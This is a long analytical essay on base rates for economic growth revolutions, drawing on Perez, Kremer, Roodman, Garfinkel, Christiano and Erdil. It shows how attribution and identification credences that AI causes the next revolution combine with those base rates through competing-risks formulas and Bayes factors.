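Carlota Perez, who studies innovation in the tradition of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, counts five revolutions since the late eighteenth century. She uses the word more broadly, for a cluster of new technologies and industries that upsets the economy and sets off a long surge of development. Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* gives approximate starting dates for the five: the industrial revolution in 1771, steam and railways in 1829, steel and electricity in 1875, cars and mass production in 1908, and information technology in 1971.

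Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, hoped to compare the data behind the various counts but found them too scant and disputed. They think nobody can show that one count is correct, because each comes from a theory meant to answer a different question.

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar study 10,000 years of general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy and make many other inventions possible. The list usually credited to them has 24 entries, from the domestication of plants to the internet and biotechnology, and more than half date from the factory system and the steam engine onwards. Other economists accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with less agreement, computing. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*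 that general-purpose technologies differ from others by degree, so there will always be borderline cases.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives the loosest count here, with four technological revolutions in the last 50 years: personal computers, the internet, mobile networks and AI.

The table applies the constant-hazard formula to each list, using calendar time. The last column is based on Hanson's speed-ups for farming and industry, and on the assumption that the events on a list caused all of the speed-up in growth over the period, in equal shares.

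| What counts as a revolution | Number and period | Chance in 80 years | Chance in a decade | Average speed-up of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of growth mode (Hanson) | 2 in 12,000 years | 1.3% | 0.17% | 60 to 250 times |
| General-purpose technology, long list | 24 in 10,000 years | 17% | 2.4% | 1.5 times |
| General-purpose technology, short list | 3 in 255 years | 61% | 11% | 3.9 times |
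| Perez's revolutions | 5 in 255 years | 79% | 18% | 2.3 times |
| General-purpose technology, long list since 1771 | 13 in 255 years | 98% | 40% | 1.4 times |
| Makrehchi's revolutions | 4 in 50 years | over 99% | 55% | none, as growth slowed |

For Perez's list, 79 percent is too low. The longest gap between her starting dates is 63 years, so every 80-year lifetime since 1771 has included the start of at least one revolution. The count also depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. The 24 general-purpose technologies come to about 1.6 per doubling, so a lifetime of four doublings would contain about six.

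These higher rates don't apply to the event this reference is about, as the last column shows. An average revolution on Perez's list would raise growth from 3.5 percent a year to about 8 percent. Explosive growth starts at 30 percent, so reaching it would take between two and three such revolutions in a row.

Even 2.3 times is a generous estimate, because it attributes everything that sped up growth to her revolutions. World output doubled in the 15 years to 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years. Her fifth revolution began in 1971, so it has so far coincided with slower world growth. This is consistent with how Bekar and colleagues define a general-purpose technology. They use its technical characteristics, such as having no close substitute, rather than its effect on the economy. In their view, such a technology can renew growth without causing a surge. Electricity could belong on the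 list even if it only kept growth going as the gains from steam ran out.

The claim that AI is "the next electricity" has a high base rate and is compatible with ordinary growth. That base rate doesn't apply to the claim that AI is the next farming.

Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, writes in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that any single improvement gives diminishing returns. The first farms to replace the plough with a tractor gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. He argues that what looks like steady exponential growth is many such improvements in succession, and that growth speeds up when they come closer together. The effect of each also depends on how much of the economy it touches. A brilliant improvement to manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because nearly everyone farmed.

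If so, the number of revolutions depends partly on how closely a historian looks. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned against having too many stories about what caused each jump, because with enough of them, growth "starts to get continuous again".

### One accelerating curve

In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, which brings the series to 1975. Alexander plotted similar figures in *1960*, a post on his earlier blog, and found that for most of history the doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century.

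In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation with two parts. First, a larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use them, so its technology improves faster. Second, until recently, people who could produce more food had more surviving children. Population growth and better technology therefore reinforced each other.

In the simplest version, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population P, and population grows in step with technology. Then

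(dP/dt)/P = k × P

where k is a constant. If k × P were fixed, this would be ordinary exponential growth. But P rises, so the growth rate rises with it. The solution is

P = 1/(k × (T − t))

which becomes infinite at the date T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call this curve a hyperbola, and economists call the pattern hyperbolic growth.

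The feedback can also be weaker. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, then B = 0 gives exponential growth and B = 1 gives Kremer's version. For any B above zero, output still becomes infinite at a finite date, which is 1/(g × B) years away if the current growth rate is g.

Kremer's theory uses a single curve for the whole of history and explains what drives it. Kremer also tested the theory on societies that had been isolated from one another, and found that those with larger initial populations had advanced faster. Hanson's curves describe growth modes without explaining them. David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were present from the start but were at first too small to measure.

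### Roodman's model and the missing explosion

Roodman's 2020 model adds chance to Kremer's mechanism. Random shocks continually change the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. With that value, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before.

Roodman's model projects an explosion in growth around the middle of this century. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and he asks what to make of the fact that "good models of the past project an impossible future".

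Such projections have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. Open Philanthropy notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Output has also fallen far behind the curve. The doubling that ended in 1960 took 20 years. If each later doubling had taken 68 percent as long as the last, the next three would have taken 14, 9 and 6 years, and output would have become infinite around 2003. They actually took 15, 20 and more than 20 years. Roodman's model also predicts too much growth after about 1990, as well as too little after about 1820. He gets a later date for infinite output because he fits the model to data that include the slowdown.

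A defender of the theory can explain the slowdown, because Kremer's loop no longer holds. Above a certain income, people stop having more children as they get richer, so more output no longer produces more people to have ideas. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that it is unclear whether growth sped up because the economy was larger or because the population was. If it was the population, we should now expect a profound slowdown. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that anyone who extends the curve to forecast an explosion has to say what will replace population growth.

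### The ancient numbers

After spending a long time on the historical data, the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote in September 2020 that he thought there was almost no evidence for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

He also analyzed the data as they stand, estimating B for population by starting in 10,000 BC and adding one data point at a time. The estimate doesn't become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. Giving more weight to points that cover longer periods changes this result, but only because of a single point, for 10,000 BC to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that point, the acceleration again doesn't appear until about the Industrial Revolution.

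Kremer found a B close to 1 for the whole period. Garfinkel replies that a test on the whole period can't distinguish the two readings. If population had not grown before 1700 and had grown at a steady 2 percent ever since, the same test would also give a B above zero. The test detects that growth is faster now than it used to be, which everyone already accepts.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B is 1, even though any value above zero leads to an explosion. Garfinkel's range for B in the period up to 1700, roughly −0.2 to 0.5, excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes positive values that would mean considerable acceleration. The top of the range is just below Roodman's 0.55.

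Christiano found one piece of ancient evidence for acceleration that doesn't need a regression, but he accepted that Garfinkel was right to reject it, because it depends on an uncertain estimate of population in the year 0. By the usual estimates, population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. The same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth, which is far more than anyone believes. That would mean growth sped up at some point between the start of farming and the start of industry. But Christiano thinks the estimate for the year 0 could well be wrong by a factor of two. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is much more plausible.

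They disagreed about what follows. Christiano thinks that when people lose a data point, they return to whatever they found more plausible beforehand, and he finds one noisy accelerating curve simpler than three separate ones. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the only period with decent figures. He thinks people take separate revolutions seriously mainly because of a popular impression that farming and industry were distinct events, and that this impression is no better founded than the numbers Garfinkel rejects.

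### Reasons to see a break

Garfinkel leans towards a break anyway, which he calls a phase transition. On this view, something held growth back until about the eighteenth century, when the obstacle went away or a new feedback began. His reasons come mostly from economic history.

The most persuasive objection is that the Industrial Revolution happened in such a small place. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet historians think its technology hardly progressed in the same period. By one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. If larger populations have more ideas, the revolution should have started in China. Christiano answers that a theory covering 10,000 years can't be expected to get the century or the country right, and that China might have industrialised a few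 hundred years later. That is a fair defence, but a theory this imprecise is much less useful for predicting the next 80 years.

Countries also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to size. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, some obstacle could have held back every country until the eighteenth century. One possible obstacle is dependence on plants and animals for energy, which coal ended.

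The sources of growth changed too. Much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets, and little came from better machines. Kremer's theory treats all of this as one process. Garfinkel argues, using an extreme case he admits is unfair, that some versions of the theory imply hunter-gatherers with today's population would soon be innovating faster than people do now.

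Garfinkel adds that most prominent economic historians believe in a break, and that economists have built workable models with one, for example where industry overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level. These models are weak evidence for a break, since economists can build models of most things. Garfinkel considers the two readings about equally plausible, given how bad the data are.

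AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) takes no position on the question in its title. It reports that the Industrial Revolution is almost exactly on trend in a crude plot of output against doubling time.

### The argument over Britain

Erdil's estimate depends on history having separate phases, and readers challenged him on this when he published the estimate in 2022. He said at first he was mystified that people took hyperbolic growth seriously, because output per person in Britain and the United States had grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries.

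One commenter replied with figures for Britain, where output per person in constant prices was about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000. It roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and grew fivefold in the twentieth, so its growth rate about doubled. The commenter conceded that under hyperbolic growth the rate would have quadrupled.

The same commenter also pointed out that total British output grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, and by about 2 percent a year from then until the early twentieth century. At 0.6 percent, output doubles in a little over 100 years, while other farming societies took more than 1,000. So three centuries before the factories, Britain's economy was already growing about ten times as fast as other farming economies. Some of this growth was recovery from the plague, but the commenter thought growth was fast even without that recovery. This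 leaves it unclear whether the revolution had already happened by 1476.

Erdil put its start in the first half of the seventeenth century and its end around the close of the Napoleonic Wars. He had relied on a sharp break in British output per person in the middle of the seventeenth century. He later found no such break in total output, and realised that the English Civil War could have caused the break in output per person. He accepted that the British figures were evidence for a smoother view than his own, and said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

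The commenter also objected that Hanson's curves have eight adjustable parameters, a huge number for such a short record, since a curve that flexible can fit almost any data. Christiano had similarly argued to Garfinkel that each particular version of a theory with more parameters starts out less likely, because the theory has to spread its probability over all their possible values. Erdil replied to the commenter that a theory of separate phases could use only five, and sketched one. He agreed that Hanson's sum of exponentials describes the transitions badly.

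The British figures weaken Erdil's case, but less than they seem to. His argument requires only that revolutions be rare compared with the doublings between them, and a transition that takes 200 years in one country can still be rare. The figures also show that the start of a revolution is hard to date to within a century or two, even in Britain, which has some of the best records. In his method, an error of that size changes the length of the farming phase by a fraction of a doubling.

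### What would separate the two readings

Better population figures for the ancient world would help most, especially for the centuries around the year 0. Archaeologists have tried to estimate these by counting the human remains and pieces of charcoal from each period. In many regions the counts rise sharply within a few thousand years, around the time intensive farming began, and then stay flat or fall. That looks more like a series of breaks than a smooth curve. But Christiano doubts that such counts track population at a time when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. He also simulated smooth but noisy growth and found that two unrelated curves joined together often fit the result well.

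The commenter on Erdil's post suggested comparing the two theories by fitting both to the data up to some year, using each to assign probabilities to growth over the next 100 years, then moving forward a century and repeating. The theory that assigned higher probabilities to what happened would win. This method penalises theories that fit past data closely but predict poorly. The commenter guessed that hyperbolic growth would win.

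Erdil thought it might, but for a reason he didn't care about. A theory could score well by predicting ordinary centuries slightly better and still predict jumps poorly. He preferred to ask a narrower question at each date: if output has just doubled over some period, what is the chance that it will grow more than eightfold over the next period of the same length? He thought a theory of separate phases would do better on that question. Such a jump has happened only once or twice in history, though, so his test would have almost no data. The result therefore depends largely on which test is used.

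Watching present growth won't settle the question quickly either. If Kremer's feedback resumed tomorrow, with B at 0.55 and output growing 3.5 percent a year (doubling every 20 years), growth would reach about 4.4 percent after a decade. That would be hard to distinguish from a decade of good growth without the feedback.

### The next 80 years

If history consists of separate phases, the earlier estimates hold, and the chance of a revolution within a lifetime is about 20 to 33 percent. Garfinkel adds that someone sure of this reading should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. He sets no deadline for that jump, so the chance within one lifetime could be much lower.

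If growth has been one accelerating curve, the chance of a revolution within a lifetime depends almost entirely on whether the feedback that accelerated growth resumes. With B at 0.55, growth would pass 30 percent a year about 46 years after the feedback resumed if output now doubles every 20 years, or about 64 years after if it doubles every 27. The exact definition of a revolution hardly matters, because growth would reach 60 times today's rate only about six years after passing 30 percent, unless physical limits stopped it first.

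For explosive growth to arrive within 80 years, then, the feedback would have to resume within the next 16 to 34 years. The accelerating curve implies a higher chance than Erdil's 25 percent only if the feedback is more than 25 percent likely to resume in that time. AI is the obvious candidate for restarting it, because if machines can do the work of researchers, more output can again pay for more minds. On this reading, someone who thinks nothing will replace population growth should expect no explosion, and so should put the chance lower than they would on Hanson's reading.

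Christiano proposed a way to forecast without choosing between them. He treated acceleration as somewhat random, on a timescale set by how fast the economy is growing, so a forecaster can use the base rate of accelerations per doubling. He gave no figure for that rate, but his list of doubling times allows a rough estimate. The doubling time fell by at least half in four of the nine comparisons between one doubling and the next, a rate of about 44 percent per doubling.

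A fall of that size is small compared with a shift to explosive growth, which would require today's growth rate to double about three times. If each doubling of output has a 44 percent chance of bringing such a fall, the chance of three or more in the next four doublings is 23 percent, close to Erdil's figure. But there have been none in the last three comparisons, and Christiano himself says that decades of slower growth should raise the estimated chance of stagnation. If the chance per doubling is now one in five, the chance of three or more falls drops to 3 percent. Both results are somewhat too low, because faster growth would fit more than four doublings into a lifetime.

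## How the belief about AI combines with the base rate

Someone who says she is 50 percent sure that AI is the next technological revolution may mean that, if a revolution comes, there is a 50 percent chance that AI causes it. This is an attribution credence, and she can hold it while thinking that any revolution is very unlikely. She may instead mean that there is a 50 percent chance that today's AI is already the start of a revolution, which is an identification credence. To be consistent, she must then think the chance that a revolution eventually happens is at least 50 percent.

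Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they study patients who may die of a disease or of something else. Nicolaie, Taylor and Legrand (2015), in *Vertical modeling*, write T for the time of a failure, such as a death, and D for its cause. They then split the joint probability of time and cause in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(T, D) = P(D | T) × P(T)

P(T, D) = P(T | D) × P(D)

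Someone with an attribution credence uses the upper equation. She uses the historical record to estimate the chance of a revolution by some date, then asks how likely AI is to be the cause. Someone with an identification credence uses the lower equation. She starts with how likely AI is to be the technology that brings the revolution, then asks how long an AI revolution would take to arrive.

Both equations hold for any consistent set of probabilities. They give different answers here because the timing in the upper equation comes from the history of farming and industry, while the timing in the lower one comes largely from a view about AI.

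Nicolaie and colleagues prefer the upper equation for patients. They object that the lower one, as others have used it, rests on a "strong, unverifiable assumption" that each patient's eventual cause of failure is fixed from the outset. A sceptic could raise a similar objection about AI, since whether today's systems have started a revolution may depend on what people do next, so there may be no fact about it yet. The arithmetic still works, because it requires only a person's probability for how things will turn out.

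### AI as one possible cause

Let B be the chance of any revolution in a given period and q the attribution credence. Then

P(AI revolution) = q × B

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of a technological revolution at 30 percent per lifetime. If q, the chance that a revolution would come from AI, is 50 percent, then the chance of an AI revolution in a lifetime is 15 percent. At the same rate, the chance of any revolution in the next decade is 4.4 percent, and the chance of an AI revolution is 2.2 percent.

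The result can't exceed B, so even someone certain that nothing except AI could cause a revolution gets only 30 percent. Raising q without changing B moves probability from other causes to AI but doesn't make a revolution more likely.

Erdil's 65 percent is an estimate of q. He finds it hard to tell a plausible story in which any other foreseeable technology causes a technological revolution, and AI research is the only fast-growing part of the economy he can seriously imagine taking over the rest.

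He won't go above 65 percent because the next revolution may come from something nobody can foresee yet, just as nobody in 1400 could foresee industry. That seems a good reason to stay well short of certainty, but not a reason to choose 65 percent over 50 or 80. Multiplying his 65 percent by the 25 percent chance of a revolution per lifetime from his timing model gives about a 16 percent chance of an AI revolution in a lifetime.

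Erdil adds that the remaining 35 percent matters less than it seems to anyone who mainly wants to know whether AGI is coming, because he thinks AGI would soon follow a revolution caused by something else. If growth became ten times as fast, with output doubling every two years instead of every 20, research that would have taken 40 years might take about four, assuming it sped up as much as the economy. He compares AGI in that case to the atomic bomb, which didn't cause the Industrial Revolution but was a notable product of it. On his numbers, the chance that AI causes a revolution within a lifetime is 16 percent, but the chance of a revolution that either comes from AGI or soon brings it is close to the full 25 percent.

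### Why q went up

It is often wrong to hold B fixed while q rises. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos, 2022) gives the standard rule that when an event has several possible causes, its total hazard is the sum of the hazards from each cause. The attribution credence at any moment is AI's hazard divided by that total. It can therefore rise because AI has become more likely to cause a revolution or because other causes have become less likely to.

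This example again starts with B at 30 percent and q at 50 percent, so the hazard from AI equals the combined hazard from all other causes. In every row below the starting values, q has risen to two-thirds.

| What changes | Any revolution in 80 years | AI revolution in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (q stays at one half) | 30% | 15% |
| AI's hazard doubles | 41% | 28% |
| The hazard from other causes halves | 23% | 16% |
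| B is held at 30% | 30% | 20% |

If someone becomes more confident in AI because she has given up on nanotechnology, she should hardly change her estimate of the chance of an AI revolution. If she becomes more confident because AI systems have improved, she should nearly double that estimate and also raise her estimate of the chance of any revolution. Multiplying a new q by the old B is right only if the probability of an AI revolution rises by exactly as much as the combined probability of the other causes falls.

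### AI as a revolution already under way

Let r be the identification credence, and let F(t) be the chance that the AI revolution has arrived within t years, supposing that today's AI really is the start of one. If it isn't, the estimate falls back on the base rate, written here as a rate per year. The chance of any revolution within t years is then

P(any revolution by t) = r × F(t) + (1 − r) × (1 − exp(−rate × t))

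This is a mixture, or weighted average, of two forecasts. Suppose that r is 50 percent and that, if AI is the technology that brings the revolution, the average wait is 20 years with a constant hazard. Then F(t) is 1 − exp(−t/20), which is 39 percent after ten years and 98 percent after 80. The base rate again gives 4.4 percent after ten years and 30 percent after 80.

| | In a decade | In 80 years |
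|---|---|---|
| Today's AI is the one, and its revolution has arrived | 0.5 × 39% = 20% | 0.5 × 98% = 49% |
| Today's AI is not the one, but a revolution has come anyway | 0.5 × 4.4% = 2% | 0.5 × 30% = 15% |
| Any revolution | 22% | 64% |

With an attribution credence of 50 percent, the chance of an AI revolution is 2.2 percent in a decade and 15 percent in a lifetime. With an identification credence of 50 percent, it is 20 percent in a decade and 49 percent in a lifetime. Someone who is "50 percent sure that AI is the one" could hold either credence, and the resulting chances for the next decade differ by a factor of nine.

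The 49 percent covers only a revolution that today's AI has already begun. A person can also hold an attribution credence, which here is the chance that a later kind of AI causes the revolution if today's AI leads nowhere and a revolution still comes. If that chance is even, it adds 7.5 points and brings the total for AI of any kind to 57 percent.

The formula also ignores the possibility that today's AI is the start of a revolution but something else brings one sooner. *Vertical modeling* and the older mixture models it criticises leave this out too. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) explains that neither approach gives every possible cause its own hypothetical date. To include the possibility, a forecaster has to imagine such dates and assume how they are related. If they are independent, the chance of any revolution rises from 22 to 23 percent for the decade and by less than half a percentage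 point for the lifetime. Monterrubio-Gómez and colleagues warn that data can't test that assumption, because people only observe the event that came first, but the effect is so small that this hardly matters here.

### Which number matters most

The next table repeats both calculations for other values of B and the credence, keeping the average wait at 20 years. An attribution credence doesn't affect the chance that a revolution of any kind happens, so its columns show the chance of an AI revolution.

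| B | Credence | Attribution: AI revolution in 80 years | Attribution: AI revolution in a decade | Identification: any revolution in 80 years | Identification: any revolution in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.3% | 28% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.7% | 54% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 1.0% | 81% | 32% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 0.9% | 44% | 11% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 2.2% | 64% | 22% |
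| 30% | 80% | 24% | 3.5% | 85% | 32% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% | 60% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 4.1% | 74% | 24% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 6.6% | 89% | 33% |

With an attribution credence, doubling either B or q doubles the answer. In practice, people's answers differ more because of B than because of q. Informed guesses about q mostly lie within a factor of two of each other, while counting by calendar time since farming and counting by output doublings give values of B that differ by a factor of 15 or more.

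When r, the credence that AI is the revolutionary technology, is high, it mostly determines the chance of a revolution within a lifetime. If r is 80 percent, raising the base rate B from 10 to 50 percent raises that chance only from 81 to 89 percent. The base rate matters more to someone who doubts that AI is the one. If r is 20 percent, the same change in B raises the chance from 28 to 60 percent.

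For the next decade, the assumed wait matters about as much as r. With B at 30 percent and r at 50 percent, an average wait of five years gives a 45 percent chance of a revolution within ten years, and an average wait of 40 years gives 13 percent. The shape of F matters too. With an average wait of 20 years, a constant hazard gives 22 percent, but the figure falls to 16 percent if nothing can happen for the first five years. A constant hazard gives a relatively high near-term chance because it treats next year as no less likely than any later year.

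Published forecasts offer a rough check on the 20-year average wait. In *My AI Opinions*, posted in June 2026, Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. By AGI he means AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. But F should count the years until growth changes, which he expects to happen some time after AGI. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI. In the scenario he thinks most likely, output rises sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s. An average wait of 20 years fits that scenario well, because its median is 14 years, which falls in 2040.

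The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points to a longer wait. The institute asked its panel for the year by which most panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they agree before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). At a constant hazard, a median of 2050 corresponds to an average wait of about 35 years, not counting any delay between AGI and faster growth. Using this wait in the worked example lowers the chance of any revolution from 22 to 15 percent in a decade, and from 64 to 60 percent in a lifetime.

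The same survey helps show which kind of credence people have in mind. It asked experts how AI's impact on society by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11 percent chance that it would rank one level higher, with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 percent chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's within about 14 years. A 30 percent base rate gives only a 6 percent chance of any revolution over 14 years, so no attribution credence could produce the 35 percent figure, even if AI were sure to be the cause. With a 20-year average wait, 35 percent corresponds to an identification credence of about 70 percent.

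Some of the experts may not have meant a revolution in growth, since Silver's scale ranks technologies by their broad effect on society. But a large gap would remain even if only half of the 35 percent involved faster growth. These forecasters have looked at AI and concluded that the rate is now higher, rather than giving AI a share of a historical rate.

### How the answer changes with the date

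So far q has been a single number, but how likely a cause is can vary from decade to decade. A figure for a whole lifetime is an average over the dates at which a revolution might come, so it may not hold for the next ten years.

When Erdil gave his 65 percent, in 2022, he found it difficult to imagine an AI revolution before output had doubled at least once more, which would take about 20 years. So his credence that a revolution would come from AI must have been well below 65 percent for the near future and above it for later decades. With B at 30 percent, one combination that averages 65 percent is 10 percent for the next 20 years and 87 percent after that. The chance of an AI revolution in the first decade is then 0.4 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if we multiply by 65 percent.

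Someone else might reach the same average the opposite way. She might think that AI is the only candidate for the next 40 years and that unknown technologies will catch up later. She would then give a 90 percent chance that a revolution in the first 40 years would come from AI, and 35 percent for one in the next 40. Her chance of an AI revolution in the first decade is 3.9 percent, nine times the other person's, although both would say they are 65 percent sure that AI will cause the next revolution.

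An identification credence also changes with time, even if nobody learns anything except that no revolution has come. Nicolaie and colleagues derive the formula for patients. Some have been cured, but nobody knows which, and the longer a patient goes without a relapse, the more likely it is that she is one of them. For AI, the credence after t quiet years is

r(t) = r × (1 − F(t)) / [r × (1 − F(t)) + (1 − r) × exp(−rate × t)]

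In the worked example, the belief about AI falls from 50 percent to 39 percent after ten years of ordinary growth, 29 percent after 20 and 14 percent after 40. Someone who is 50 percent sure today and expects an average wait of 20 years should already know that ten more years of ordinary growth would lower her belief by 11 points. If she is still at 50 percent in 2036, she should be able to name the other evidence that offset the drop, or admit that she now expects a longer wait.

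This also means that the share of the hazard due to today's AI shrinks as years pass without a revolution. The share is 92 percent at the outset and 64 percent after 40 such years. After 80 it is 23 percent, because by then today's AI has probably turned out not to be the technology that brings a revolution.

### Why a high identification credence needs evidence

An identification credence of 50 percent more than doubles the chance of a revolution in a lifetime, from 30 to 64 percent. Nobody can get that increase just by deciding to split the future into two cases. If the base rate is 30 percent before anyone looks at AI, the weighted average of the cases has to come to 30 percent as well. Write r₀ for the identification credence before any evidence, and G(t) for the chance of a revolution by t if today's AI is not the start of one. Then

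r₀ × F(t) + (1 − r₀) × G(t) = B(t)

Since G can't be negative, r₀ can't be larger than B(t)/F(t). With a 20-year average wait, that ratio is 31 percent over a lifetime and 11 percent over a decade, and it falls to 9 percent for very short periods. The condition has to hold for every period, so r₀ can be at most 9 percent.

A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. A 30 percent chance per lifetime means that revolutions come about 220 years apart on average. If each has a run-up of about 20 years, during which its cause already exists but growth hasn't yet changed, then about 20 of every 220 years fall in a run-up. A person who knows nothing else about her own time should put the chance that she is living in one at about 9 percent. She should put the chance that she is living in a run-up involving AI lower still.

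She needs evidence to get from there to 50 or 80 percent. The table shows how strong that evidence has to be if she starts from the highest r₀ that each base rate allows.

| Chance of any revolution in a lifetime | Average time between revolutions | Highest r₀ | Bayes factor for r = 50% | Bayes factor for r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (calendar years since farming) | 6,000 years | 0.3% | 300 | 1,200 |
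| 10% | 760 years | 2.6% | 37 | 150 |
| 30% | 220 years | 8.9% | 10 | 41 |
| 50% | 115 years | 17% | 4.8 | 19 |

The base rate hardly affects the forecast of someone who is already 80 percent sure that AI will bring a technological revolution, but it determines how much evidence she needed to become that sure. Someone who counts calendar years, as deBoer does, can reasonably ask for evidence 30 times as strong as what someone who accepts Alexander's 30 percent needs.

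The factor of 300 in the top row is also larger than the 75 needed under the calendar count for an even chance of a revolution within a lifetime, because the claim that a revolution has already started and will arrive in about 20 years is more specific than the claim that one will come within 80. If she expects a slower revolution, she needs less evidence. Doubling the average wait to 40 years doubles the highest r₀, because each revolution then has twice as long a run-up.

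The same principle applies to evidence that hasn't arrived yet. Probability theorists call it the law of total expectation. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* applies it to belief and explains that expecting to see evidence is no reason to change one's mind before seeing it. A small chance of strong evidence for a claim has to be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence against it.

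Suppose a forecaster starts with a 9 percent credence that AI will bring the revolution, and watches for a sign of progress. She thinks the sign has a 90 percent chance of appearing if AI will bring it and a 9 percent chance if it won't, which makes a Bayes factor of 10. The overall chance of the sign is 16 percent. If it appears, her credence rises to 50 percent, and if it doesn't, her credence falls to 1 percent. The average of those two credences, weighted by how likely each is, is 9 percent again.

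It is a common mistake to become far more confident if AI keeps improving but no less confident if it stalls, on the grounds that the stall is temporary. If a stall wouldn't lower someone's credence, continued progress shouldn't raise it. If they expect the progress, their credence should already reflect most of its effect. A sceptic who treats every setback as proof and dismisses every advance as hype makes the same mistake in reverse.

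### Counting AI twice

The mixture formula has a flaw, which the worked example did not correct. A base rate from the historical record covers every possible cause of a technological revolution, including AI. The formula uses this full rate even for the case where today's AI does not bring the revolution, so that case still includes some probability that today's AI does.

The coherence equation gives the correction. If r₀ was 9 percent, then G over a lifetime is (30 − 0.09 × 98)/0.91, or about 23 percent. Using 23 percent instead of 30 in the worked example lowers the chance of any revolution from 64 to 61 percent. Removing AI altogether from the case where today's systems fail would probably go too far. It assumes their failure would show that machines can't do the job, but a different kind of AI could still succeed later. If AI is removed, using Erdil's 65 percent as its share of the rate,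 other causes alone give 12 percent in a lifetime, and the total falls to 55 percent. For the next decade the choice barely matters, because removing AI altogether lowers the total only from 22 to 20 percent.

Combining estimates from different methods can cause larger errors. Davidson gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, and Erdil's model gives a 25 percent chance of any revolution in a lifetime. Erdil's 25 percent already includes revolutions that AI causes, so most or all of Davidson's 20 percent lies inside it. Treating the two estimates as separate routes to a revolution would give 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40 percent, which is too high.

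Davidson's 20 percent is already the chance of AGI, so it would also be a mistake to multiply it by the chance that a revolution, if one happened, would come from AI. The right multiplier is the chance that AGI would bring a revolution. If that were about 80 percent, his method would give a 16 percent chance of an AI revolution in a lifetime, the same as Erdil's.

A reader can also count the same evidence twice. Davidson's versions of the base rate that use researchers and computing power already include the growth of both. A reader who starts from one of them can treat what AI systems can do as new evidence, but she can't raise the estimate again merely because spending on AI has boomed.

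Erdil's 65 percent calls for similar care, because he partly bases it on how fast AI is growing compared with everything else. Suppose someone multiplies it by the 9 percent chance of being in a run-up, which gives a 6 percent chance of being in a run-up that involves AI. To reach an identification credence of 50 percent, she then needs a Bayes factor of about 16. She can't count AI's rapid growth toward that factor to the extent that the 65 percent already reflects it.

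## What present evidence says about whether AI is the one

Evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 multiplies the odds of a claim by 5. It would raise Alexander's estimate of the chance of a revolution in a lifetime from 30 percent (odds of 3 to 7) to 68 percent (15 to 7). The same factor would raise the chance of an AI revolution in the next decade from 2.2 percent to only 10 percent. Raising that chance from 2.2 to 50 percent would take a factor of about 45.

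| Claim | Prior | After a Bayes factor of 5 | Factor needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any revolution in 80 years | 30% | 68% | 2.3 |
| AI revolution in 80 years | 15% | 47% | 5.7 |
| Any revolution in a decade | 4.4% | 19% | 22 |
| AI revolution in a decade | 2.2% | 10% | 45 |

The AI rows assume an attribution credence of 50 percent. Erdil's factor of 6 for any revolution within about 40 years lies between the two rows for any revolution.

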